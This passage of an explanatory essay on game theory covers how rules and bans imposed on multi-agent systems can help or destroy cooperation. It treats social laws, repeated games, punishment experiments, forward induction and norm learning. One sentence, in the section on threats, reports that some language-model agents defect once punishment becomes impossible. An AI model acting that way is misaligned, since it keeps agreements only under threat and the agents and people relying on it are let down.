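Gisches and Rapoport then tried a harder case with 180 students in ten groups of 18. The smaller network had four routes. Adding two links created two more routes and raised the equilibrium cost of a trip from 190 to 240 points. Each student received 290 points per round and kept what was left after the cost of the trip, which comes to 100 points in equilibrium without the links and 50 with them. Every group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. After each round, students in half the groups saw everyone's choices and payoffs, while the rest saw only their own payoff and the traffic on their own route.

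| | Average points per round with the extra links | Average points per round without them |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium prediction | 50 | 100 |
| Students who saw everyone's choices | 56.6 | 91.0 |
| Students who saw only their own route | 62.9 | 93.5 |

By the last ten rounds with the links, about 16 of 18 students per group were using the two new routes when they had full information, and about 15 when they did not. Seeing everyone's choices did not help the students cooperate, and may have helped them discover the tempting routes sooner. A few students kept using the old routes to the end. Gisches and Rapoport suggest they may have been trying to set an example, though hardly anyone else did the same.

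The doubling of earnings somewhat overstates the effect, because travel costs fell by only 21% and the fixed allowance magnified the change. Every group played the smaller network second, so practice could also explain part of the improvement. This seems unlikely to matter much, since order had no effect in the earlier experiment and students split across the four routes roughly as predicted from the first few rounds onward. I would be more cautious about applying the result to small groups of agents that can communicate, since the students could not.

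Real networks may contain many such traps. Gisches and Rapoport cite a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that large random networks of a certain kind almost always contain a route whose removal would speed up travel. They also cite two limits on what a designer can achieve. Finding the harmful link is computationally hard in general, and when travel times rise linearly with traffic, an added link can lengthen trips by at most a third. In the example with 4,000 drivers, the increase from 65 to 80 minutes is 23%.

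### Social laws

Computer scientists have studied universal bans for artificial agents since the early 1990s under the name "social laws". In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every interaction, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else. A rule such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

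They define a useful law in terms of "focal states", the situations an agent may start from or want to reach (unrelated to Schelling's focal points). A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail this test because it is too weak to stop others from getting in the way, or so strict that the agent can't get there legally. Forbidding all movement, for example, would prevent every collision but would also stop agents from reaching any other focal state.

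Shoham and Tennenholtz study traffic laws for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Their first law makes every robot move constantly along one winding loop through the whole grid. The robots never collide, but one may need about *n*² steps to reach an adjacent square, or 10,000 steps on a 100 by 100 grid. Their second law lets robots sense their immediate neighbors. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and adds detailed rules for the blocks in between. If the robots are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes roughly *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip of length *n* takes about three times as long.

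Designing such laws automatically is hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so a proposed law is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In their proof, an agent must pass through a series of steps. At each step it can choose from a few actions, each of which works only if the law forbids its opposite. The designer must decide which action in each pair of opposites to forbid so that at least one action works at every step, which is a standard hard problem in logic. The problem becomes manageable if, for instance, an agent's state splits into a small number of components and only a few laws affect each one. The designer also has to solve it only once, before the agents start work.

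When several laws are useful for the same system, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) suggests choosing a minimal one, meaning that no other useful law forbids strictly less. Agents then keep as much freedom as possible to adapt when their goals change. This suits robots that only need to stay out of each other's way, but it can conflict with cooperation. In Chicken, if the goal is simply to prevent a crash, a minimal law bars only one car from driving on, even though barring both gives the drivers a higher total payoff.

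### Would agents obey a social law?

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all agents obey, and they leave the effect of rogue agents as an open question. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else keeps. On the winding loop, for example, a robot that thought the risk of a collision was small might cut across to save thousands of steps.

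Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, addresses this objection for games played once. A law is useful if each player has a permitted action that guarantees at least a chosen payoff, as long as the other player obeys. The law is stable only if no forbidden action guarantees a player more than the permitted ones do, and all of a player's permitted actions guarantee the same amount. Tennenholtz assumes that agents judge an action by its worst case, which suits a contractor who has promised a client a certain result.

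The ban on hare is stable by this standard, since stag guarantees 5 against an obedient partner and hare only 3. The bans on defection and on driving on are useful but not stable. In Basu and Weibull's game, the law against Top and Left guarantees each player 2 and is stable. A law prescribing a single cell that gives both players at least 2 would not be stable, because one of them could always gain by switching. Tennenholtz shows more generally that some games have a stable law that leaves players a choice but no stable rule that prescribes one combination of actions. Finding a stable law is again intractable in general.

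Later work lets agents try out norms and keep the ones that pay. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, simulated cars at a crossroads. Their software detects situations in which cars might collide, hands out different norms for each situation, and spreads the norms that earn more than average. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a car with a different norm does worse. (If the two do equally well, the established norm must do better against the newcomer.)

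A car earned 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. When two cars met and only one had to stop, the population settled on giving way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. Either norm prevents the collision. Both are universal bans because every car has the same rule, but the rule stops only the car on a particular side. The population did not settle on "always give way" in these encounters, because a car that drives on while the other waits earns 1 instead of 0.7. Morales and colleagues then ran 100 simulations in which they repeatedly introduced cars with random alternative norms, and the established norms prevailed in all of them.

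The results depended heavily on the cars' preferences. The cars settled on never giving way when stopping was worth no more to them than a collision, and the norms prevented no collisions. When stopping was worth as much as driving on, they settled on always giving way and stood still indefinitely. Morales and colleagues conclude that their method can't produce norms that prevent collisions among cars that are indifferent to colliding, and they propose adding sanctions.

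### What the designer must know

A universal ban selects a cooperative equilibrium if that equilibrium uses only permitted actions and every worse equilibrium uses at least one forbidden action. The ban also must not create a new bad equilibrium. If hunters could stay at home for a sure payoff of 1, a ban on hunting hare would make both staying at home an equilibrium, and both would get less than if they both hunted hare. If the ban leaves players a choice, as it does here, they also need to know that it binds the others.

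Checking these conditions takes a good deal of information. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose movements sometimes go wrong. Its method first finds every action that could be optimal for each robot if the others stayed out of its way. It then finds the combination of those actions that would be worst for a given robot and compares the result with what that robot could earn undisturbed. The designer therefore needs a model of the environment and at least a rough idea of how much each agent values every situation it might be in.

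In the simplest example, two robots at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid want to trade places. Without a rule, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision. A rule that allows only clockwise moves gets both robots to their goals, as does one that allows only counterclockwise moves. Neither robot would gain by breaking the rule in force.

Fernandez and colleagues also tested a law that forbids fast movement, which sounds just as safe but helped only in some settings. In their test, slow steps carried twice the penalty of fast ones but never failed. For robots passing in opposite lanes, the law helped when fast steps often failed, but only added to the penalties when fast steps always succeeded. When the robots had to trade corners and no rule specified which way to go around, the law increased the penalties without reducing the threat of collisions.

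A designer's mistake about payoffs can stay hidden as long as enforcement works. Suppose a lone hare hunter earns 6 instead of the 3 the designer assumed. Hare is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Under a strict ban on hunting hare, both hunters still go for stag and earn 5 each, as the designer expected. Records of attempts that the shield blocked are more informative than these outcomes. A hunter who expects its partner to hunt stag has no reason to try for hare under the assumed payoffs, but loses nothing by trying under the actual ones.

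## When does forbidding an action destroy a good equilibrium?

In a stag hunt, banning hare hunting helps the two hunters because it removes their worse equilibrium and leaves the better one. A ban can just as easily remove the better equilibrium. It may forbid the cooperative action itself, which can easily happen when cooperating is the more dangerous choice. It may also forbid a sanction that nobody ever uses but whose threat deters defection.

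### When cooperating is the risky choice

If a developer forbids any action that could end in a loss, agents in the stag hunt can't hunt stag, because a lone stag hunter earns −1. They then get 2 each instead of 5. Two purchasing agents could have the same problem if they can get a bulk discount only when each prepays for half the order. A rule against payments that might be lost would make each buy alone at full price.

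The damage can persist after the developer lifts the ban, because neither hunter gains by being the only one to return to stag. While the ban is in place, the developer would not notice anything wrong, because the hunters never break the rule and never lose anything.

A more general rule would forbid whichever action has the worse worst case. Its effect depends on where the danger lies:

| Game | Worst case when cooperating | Worst case when defecting | Forbidden action | Payoff under the rule |
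|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | −1 | 2 | Stag | 2 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 1 | Cooperate | 1 each |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | Drive on | 7 each |

A cautious rule produces cooperation in Chicken, where the selfish action is also the dangerous one, but prevents it in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the dangerous action. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the rule changes nothing, because the players would defect anyway, but in repeated play it rules out the cooperation they could otherwise achieve.

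A developer worried about losses can often reduce the loss instead of banning the action. For example, an escrow service could hold each agent's prepayment and return it unless both arrive. If this raises a lone stag hunter's payoff from −1 to 0, the rule no longer bans stag, and stag becomes the better choice when the other hunter is more than 50% likely to choose it, down from 60%.

### Cooperation that rests on a threat

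An equilibrium survives a ban if its strategies use only permitted actions. In a repeated game, a strategy specifies what a player will do after every possible history, including those with defections that never occur in equilibrium. A ban can therefore break an equilibrium by removing an action that players never take but would take after a defection.

How much this matters depends on the players' patience. Let *R* be the payoff per round from mutual cooperation, *T* the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and *V* the payoff per round once punishment starts. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts relative to the present one. Benoît and Krishna (1998) note in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that δ can also stand for the probability of another round.

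A player who always cooperates earns *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which equals *R*/(1 − δ). A player who defects now and faces punishment forever after earns *T* + δ*V*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

*R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*V*, which is the same as δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *V*).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the punishment is mutual defection, so the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. Players with a lower discount factor can't sustain cooperation in every round.

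A ban can raise or lower this threshold. If it blocks the most profitable kind of defection and lowers *T* from 5 to 4, the threshold falls to 1/3, and cooperation becomes easier. If it blocks the harshest retaliation and raises *V* from 1 to 2, the threshold rises to 2/3. A ban that does both leaves the threshold at 1/2.

Benoît and Krishna give an example in which a small change in *T* determines whether cooperation can last. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and the chance of another round starts high but falls toward 1/2. If a lone defector earns 5, cooperation requires a chance of at least 3/5. The players know that the chance will eventually drop below that, so cooperation must end at some point. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If a lone defector earns 4, the threshold is 1/2. The chance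 always stays above that, so cooperation can last.

At the other extreme, a rule meant to prevent feuds could forbid agents to treat anyone worse because of past behavior. If a cooperator must keep cooperating after a defection, *V* equals *T*, and a selfish partner has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is. Some language-model agents likewise start to defect once punishment becomes impossible.

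### An action that nobody uses

A third action added to the prisoner's dilemma shows how a ban on a sanction works. Call it H, for harm. A player who chooses H earns 0 against a cooperator or a defector and −2 against another H. A player who cooperates or defects against H earns −3. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, 0 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
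| H | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

H looks like an obvious action to forbid because it hurts the other player badly and is never the best reply to cooperation or defection. But it is the best reply to itself, since −2 is better than −3. When played once, the game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes: mutual defection at 1 each and mutual H at −2 each.

H also lowers each player's minmax payoff from 1 to −2. This is the lowest payoff a player's opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. Without H, the worst the opponent can do is defect, and the player then earns 1 by defecting too.

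If the players threaten to switch to H forever after any defection, the minimum discount factor for full cooperation is (5 − 3)/(5 + 2), or 2/7. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to choose H does best by choosing H too. If a developer bans H, the harshest remaining threat is mutual defection, and the minimum goes back up to 1/2. Players with a discount factor between 2/7 and 1/2 then lose full cooperation. Neither of them ever used H, so a developer who audited their past behavior would have had reason to think the ban was harmless.

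Some cooperation survives the ban. Players with a discount factor of at least 1/4 can take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and defect permanently if either breaks the pattern. But this is worse overall and less fair. At a discount factor of 0.4, the player who defects first averages about 3.6 per round and the other about 1.4.

For more patient players, the ban is an improvement. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove this for two players even when every threat has to be credible. With more players, they need a further condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. As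 long as H is available, two players can get stuck choosing it forever at −2 each. With H banned, neither can get stuck with an average payoff below 1, and full cooperation is still possible if the discount factor is at least 1/2.

With these payoffs, the ban does harm only in short relationships. If the discount factor is the chance of another round, the thresholds of 2/7 and 1/2 correspond to averages of 1.4 and 2 rounds. The range between them is much wider when ordinary defection is a weak punishment. If mutual defection gave each player 2.8 instead of 1, the threshold without H would be 0.91, or about 11 rounds, while the threshold with H would still be 2/7.

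### When the last round is known

The ban on H does more damage when the players know when the game will end. Suppose they play exactly twice and care equally about both rounds. They can agree to cooperate in the first round, then defect in the second if both cooperated and play H if either did not. A player who sticks to the plan earns 3 + 1 = 4, while one who defects in the first round earns 5 − 2 = 3, so both stick to the plan.

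Without H, both players will defect in the second round whatever happened in the first. Defecting in the first round then goes unpunished, so they defect there too and earn a total of 2 each instead of 4. The gap grows with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, the players can cooperate nine times and earn 28 each with H, but they earn only 10 each without it.

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) generalizes this. Under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end has equilibria with average payoffs close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minmax payoff. The key condition is that each player gets different payoffs in different equilibria of the one-shot game. Near the end, the players can then promise the better equilibrium as a reward and threaten the worse one as a punishment. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because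 it has only one equilibrium, and H supplies the second.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) weakens the requirement. It can be enough for only some players to have two different equilibrium payoffs, if the threat of the lower payoff can induce them to discipline the others. So a ban that seems to affect only one agent's options could remove the threat that sustains cooperation in the whole group.

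Agents that can exchange messages may lose less from a ban on sanctions than the simple theory suggests, because their threats were less credible to begin with. After a defection in the first round, both players would rather defect in the second round than play H, since 1 is better than −2. If they can talk, they will probably agree to skip the punishment. A player who foresees this has no reason to fear H, so cooperation collapses even without a ban. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1993) find that, in some games, renegotiation leaves only one possible long-run payoff for each player.

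### Limits that weaken both temptation and threat

Many safety rules, such as spending limits, cap the size of an action instead of banning it. Economists have studied a similar cap in markets where firms have limited production capacity. Brock and Scheinkman (1985), in *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, ask when such firms can keep prices high without a binding agreement. Each firm is tempted to undercut the others and take their customers, but the threat of a price war deters it.

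A capacity limit weakens the temptation because a firm that undercuts the rest can't serve all the customers it attracts. It also weakens the threat, because firms with little capacity can't flood the market and drive prices down. Brock and Scheinkman's 1981 working paper gives formulas for both effects. The table applies them to five firms that have no production costs and can together sell 100 − *P* units at price *P*. Their joint profit is highest at a price of 50, where each firm sells 10 units and earns 500 per round.

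| Capacity of each firm | Earnings from undercutting once (*T*) | Earnings per round in a price war (*V*) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 2,500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 600 | 480 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 550 | 495 | 0.91 |

Cutting capacity from 50 to 20 makes the high price easier to sustain, mostly because undercutting pays less. Below 20, the price war becomes so mild that the high price gets harder to sustain again. At a capacity of 11, a firm gains only 50 by undercutting, but the price war that follows costs it only 5 per round.

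The price war in this example already holds each firm to its minmax payoff, so the firms have no harsher threat available. *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (1987) shows that credible punishments can hold firms to their minmax payoffs in a broader class of markets.

A developer who caps what each agent can spend or consume should expect the same pattern, in which a moderate cap supports cooperation and a very tight one undermines it. (Customers would prefer the firms to fail, and weakening retaliation is one way to break up a cartel.)

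### Do people cooperate less without sanctions?

The theory above assumes that players punish only when doing so benefits them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested what people do when punishing doesn't benefit them. In each of ten periods, four students received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens. But if everybody contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens instead of 20.

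In one condition, the students could also punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that period. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Since everyone knew which period was the last, selfish students would never have paid to punish, and the option should have made no difference.

It made a very large difference:

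| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each period, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each period, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Some of the sessions come close to a direct test of banning punishment. Four groups with fixed membership played ten periods with punishment and then ten without it. Average contributions were 18.1 tokens in the last period with punishment, fell as soon as it was removed, and were down to 3.6 tokens by the final period.

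Unlike H, which was only a threat, these sanctions were used. Students punished heavily at first, and in the first period groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. When groups stayed fixed, those with punishment earned more from the fourth period on, and about 20% more by the last. When groups changed every period, it took nine periods for those with punishment to earn more. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, a more recent experiment, similarly finds that earnings were low early on and then rose steadily.

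Fehr and Gächter also report that, in fixed groups, 89% of sanctions against students who had held something back led them to contribute more in the next period. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, objects that this doesn't prove the sanctions worked, because the students may have been following the example of more generous group members. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the comparison between periods with and without the option to sanction.

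Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment mainly to anger at free riders. An AI agent trained only to maximize its own payoff would have no reason to punish in this game, so forbidding punishment would not leave a group of such agents worse off. Agents that have picked up human habits from their training data might behave more like the students.

### When sanctions do more harm than good

More cooperation does not always mean higher earnings. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the game with H. Pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round. Some had a third action, which cost 1 and took 4 from the other player.

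The third action raised the share of cooperative choices from 21% to 52% in one version of the game and from 43% to 60% in another. But it did not significantly change average earnings in either, because losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation. The students who punished most tended to earn least. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished and usually responded to defection by defecting.

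The threshold formula helps explain why punishment added so little. Without the third action, full cooperation required a 2/3 chance of another round in the first version and a 1/2 chance in the second. The actual chance was 3/4, so the threat of ordinary defection was already enough to sustain full cooperation. Unlike H, the third action is never a selfish player's best choice in a single round, even against someone who is punishing.

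*When Punishment Pays* (2013) argues that the result provides little evidence about larger groups. In a pair, a player can punish a defector by defecting. In a group of four, withholding a contribution hurts the cooperators as much as the free rider, so a sanction aimed at one person has an advantage. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) supports the claim about pairs. It paired stronger players with weaker ones and found that defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishment did not make this more likely, and sometimes provoked retaliation. This suggests that a ban on targeted sanctions is safer between two agents than in a large team.

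People also punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a version of the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they did just as harshly as they punished free riders. Revenge seems to be part of the reason, since students who were punished in one period were more likely to punish cooperators in the next.

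Where this was common, cooperation was lower. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative, and in some cities punishment did not raise contributions. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) finds that sanctions have only modest effects when their targets can retaliate, whether the players are individuals or teams of three.

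Whether punishment helps a group depends on the game. In the largest study, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), 7,100 people played 360 versions of a public goods game, which varied in 14 features such as group size, length and the cost of punishing. The effect of punishment on the group's earnings ranged from −44% to +43% across versions, measured on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation.

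In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Alsobay and colleagues report that punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% on average but lowered earnings on that scale from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of experiments, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and that drop may be due to chance. Banning punishment would therefore have left these groups slightly better off on average, even though they would have contributed less.

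Communication mattered about three times as much as any other feature. Punishment worked best in groups that could talk, and longer games made it more effective only in those groups. This fits poorly with the renegotiation argument, which implies that talking should weaken threats. Perhaps people use the conversation to agree on what everyone should contribute, so that sanctions fall on those who contribute less and soon become unnecessary. Among AI agents, exchanging messages could either strengthen or weaken threats, so a developer would have to test the agents before deciding whether to forbid retaliation.

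### What an unused option reveals

An option can also help a group when a player turns it down, because the refusal can show what that player plans to do. Suppose the first hunter can take a job that pays a sure 4 instead of joining the stag hunt, and the second hunter sees the choice. Hunting hare pays 3 at most, so if the first hunter turns the job down, the second can infer that the first plans to hunt stag. The second hunter therefore hunts stag too, and both earn 5.

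Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. A player infers what another player intends to do from the options that player has turned down. If a developer removes the outside job, the first hunter has nothing to turn down, and the hunters are back in the ordinary stag hunt, where they may well end up with 2 each.

How much the second hunter can infer from the first turning down the job depends on what the job pays. If it pays 4, more than hunting hare ever could, the second hunter can soundly infer that the first will hunt stag. At 2.5 the inference is weaker, because the first hunter might be hoping to get 3 by hunting hare while the other hunts stag. Below 2, the second hunter learns nothing, since even mutual hare hunting pays more than the job.

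Even an option that only wastes wealth can help. Suppose the first hunter can publicly destroy 1.5 units of its own wealth before the hunt. If it did so and then hunted hare, it would have at most 1.5, whereas hunting hare without destroying anything guarantees 2. Destroying the wealth would therefore make sense only if it planned to hunt stag. Seeing this, the second hunter would hunt stag too, and the first would end up with 3.5.

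The first hunter can count on 3.5 by destroying its wealth. If it keeps the wealth, it must expect more than 3.5, and hunting hare yields at most 3. So keeping the wealth also signals that it will hunt stag. Both hunters then hunt stag and get 5 each without destroying anything. A rule against wasting resources would remove the reasoning that leads them to this better equilibrium, even though the rule would seem harmless here.

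This argument works only if the second hunter knows that the option exists, knows roughly what it is worth, and believes that the first hunter passed it up on purpose. The wasteful version also requires each hunter to reason about what the other would have concluded from something that did not happen. The outside-job version takes fewer steps of reasoning, so it is more likely to work in practice.

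An unused option does not always help both sides. In Chicken, suppose the first driver can stay home for a sure 8. Swerving pays at most 7, so a first driver who sets out anyway must intend to drive on. The second driver therefore swerves and earns 3, while the first earns 9. Banning the option here removes the first driver's advantage but does not destroy a cooperative equilibrium.

A ban on defection can hide intentions in a similar way. Suppose a hunter thinks an unfamiliar partner is equally likely to be a type that always hunts stag when free to choose or a type that always hunts hare. Seeing the partner freely choose stag once would reveal its type. Under a ban on hare, both types hunt stag, so even after a hundred successful hunts, the hunter still thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner is the stag type. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the partner will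 also hunt stag is above 60%, so the hunter switches to hare if the developer lifts the ban. A temporary ban may therefore fail to establish lasting cooperation among agents that consider why the others cooperated.

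## Can limits on what agents believe do the same work?

If a hunter returns to hare as soon as a ban ends, the problem is its belief about the other hunter, so a developer could try to correct that belief and leave both actions available. Suppose each hunter must assume that the other will hunt stag with probability at least 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.6. At 0.7, stag earns 3.2 on average and hare earns 2.7, and the gap widens as the probability rises. Both therefore hunt stag and earn 5 each, so their expectation of cooperation turns out to be correct.

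The same optimism does nothing for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better under any belief, and it is disastrous in Chicken. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability above 0.6 does best to drive on, so two optimistic drivers crash. Chicken calls for pessimism:

| Each player must assume that the other... | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
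| cooperates at least 70% of the time | Both hunt stag, 5 each (belief true) | Both defect, 1 each (belief false) | Both drive on, 0 each (belief false) |
| defects at least 50% of the time | Both hunt hare, 2 each (belief true) | Both defect, 1 each (belief true) | Both swerve, 7 each (belief false) |

A belief restriction can thus make both drivers swerve, which no correlation device can guarantee. But the restriction achieves this only if both drivers continue to hold false beliefs about each other.

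### Can the restriction survive reasoning?

Agents that reason about each other may come to reject such a belief. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) gives a procedure for checking this. In a game played once, the procedure starts with every action and removes actions in rounds. An action survives a round only if it is a best reply to some belief that satisfies the restriction and assigns zero probability to the other agents' actions removed in earlier rounds. The procedure stops when a round removes nothing.

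In the stag hunt with the 0.7 restriction, the first round removes hare. In the second round, each hunter must be certain that the other will hunt stag, which the restriction allows, so stag survives. A weaker restriction, such as "at least 0.5", removes nothing, because hare is still the best reply when a hunter believes the other will hunt stag with probability 0.55.

The pessimistic drivers fail this check. The first round removes driving on, so in the second each driver must be certain that the other will swerve. But the restriction caps that probability at 0.5, so no belief is allowed and no action survives. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note that the procedure can eliminate every action in this way when a restriction conflicts with what players can infer about each other. The drivers therefore earn 7 each only if neither considers what an equally cautious driver would do.

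The procedure assumes that the restrictions are common knowledge. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (2024) calls a restriction "transparent" when it holds and everyone commonly believes that it holds. Two restricted stag hunters don't need transparency, since each hunts stag because of its own assumption. If only one is restricted, the other needs to know about the restriction to work out that its partner will hunt stag and do the same.

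Accurate beliefs about payoffs can also take the place of a ban. In one of Battigalli and Siniscalchi's examples, a planner wants to give an object to whichever of two agents values it more, but only the agents know which one that is. Each can enter or stay out. A lone entrant gets the object free, while two entrants each pay a small fee and then bid against each other. After a few rounds of elimination, the agent with the lower value stays out without being forbidden to enter, because it expects to pay the fee and lose.

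### Agreements that nobody enforces

A promise without a penalty can influence players only through their beliefs, so *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning* (Catonini, 2019) treats a non-binding agreement as a restriction on beliefs. On the standard view, such agreements, like focal points, can hold only at a Nash equilibrium in a game played once with simultaneous moves. They can achieve more when the game has several stages.

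In Catonini's example, Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column. If they choose N and E, they go on to a second stage.

| First stage | W | E |
|---|---|---|
| N | 3, 3 | Go to second stage |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Second stage | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

In the only equilibrium of the second stage, both randomize evenly, which gives Ann 1.5 and Bob 3.5 on average. Bob prefers 3.5 to the 3 he gets from N and W, so he would answer N with E. Ann foresees this and chooses S, and they end up with 2 each.

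Now suppose they agree on N and W, and also agree that Ann will choose U if Bob plays E. If Bob believes this, E earns him at most 2, so he sticks to W. If he plays E anyway, Ann can't think both that he is rational and that he believed the agreement. Catonini assumes that she still considers him rational, so she concludes that he didn't believe her. He may then have expected D, in which case he will play L to get 6, and U is her best reply to L. Carrying out her threat therefore makes sense, so Bob can believe it, and both earn 3.

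Catonini calls an agreement credible if players can still believe in it after this kind of reasoning, and self-enforcing if players who believe in it are also sure to produce the outcomes it prescribes. An agreement on N and W that doesn't mention what Ann will do after E is credible but not self-enforcing, because Bob might hope she will choose D.

More detail can weaken an agreement. Catonini also considers a firm that wants to keep a rival out of its market. If the firm announces the exact low price it will charge, a rival that enters has not believed the announcement, and the firm may have good reason to charge a different price. If the firm announces only a production method that suits low prices, a rival could believe it and still enter, hoping for a price at the top of the likely range. The firm can work out what such a rival would charge, and its best reply is a price too low for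 the rival to profit. So for some entry costs, the vaguer announcement keeps the rival out. An instruction to AI agents that specifies every reaction may have the same weakness as the exact price announcement, because a violation leaves the other agents unsure what the violator was thinking.

### Assuming that others share some norms

The restrictions so far require a developer to know in advance which behavior agents should expect. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume only that the others follow some shared set of norms. The agents then have to learn what those norms are. The shared assumption works like a correlation device, because agents that reach the same conclusion about the norms also have matching expectations of one another.

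Each agent starts with a low probability for each of 68 possible norms. When another agent acts, the observer works out how likely that action would be if the other agent were pursuing its own interests while obeying a given norm. It then updates the norm's probability by Bayes' rule, treating each norm separately to keep the calculation manageable. For example, if an agent walks around a tree full of apples on someone else's land, that is evidence for a norm against taking them. Each agent either follows every norm whose probability passes a threshold, or picks norms at random according to their probabilities and follows those for a while.

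The agents live in a simulated orchard built with DeepMind's Melting Pot software. They earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back faster when there are more apples nearby and more slowly as a river gets dirty. Somebody has to clean the river, but cleaning earns no apples. In the main experiments, three experienced agents followed five norms. For instance, cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, and farmers had to give them apples in return.

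A newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps of watching, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. One imaginary norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The newcomer never saw anyone move then, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also tended to miss the duty to pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which looked like evidence against the duty.

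Groups that followed all five norms collected more apples than groups that followed none, and far fewer of their fields dried out. This comparison shows that the norms were useful, but it provides little evidence of how much the assumption of shared norms contributed, since no group had the same rules built in. The agents also had a second reason to cooperate, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave them an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. Without that penalty, a selfish cleaner who had learned the norm perfectly could still prefer to pick apples.

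In another test, agents died and newcomers replaced them. The norm against eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties attached to a role were much less durable, and groups could forget them even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch, and agents often abandoned a duty halfway through because they reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps.

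Three agents that started with no norms also converged on a shared set, although many of those norms served no purpose. Each agent assumed that the others already knew the rules, so it could mistake a partner's experiment for an established norm. The agents then followed the norms they had inferred, which turned them into shared rules.

### A partner who might be bound to reciprocate

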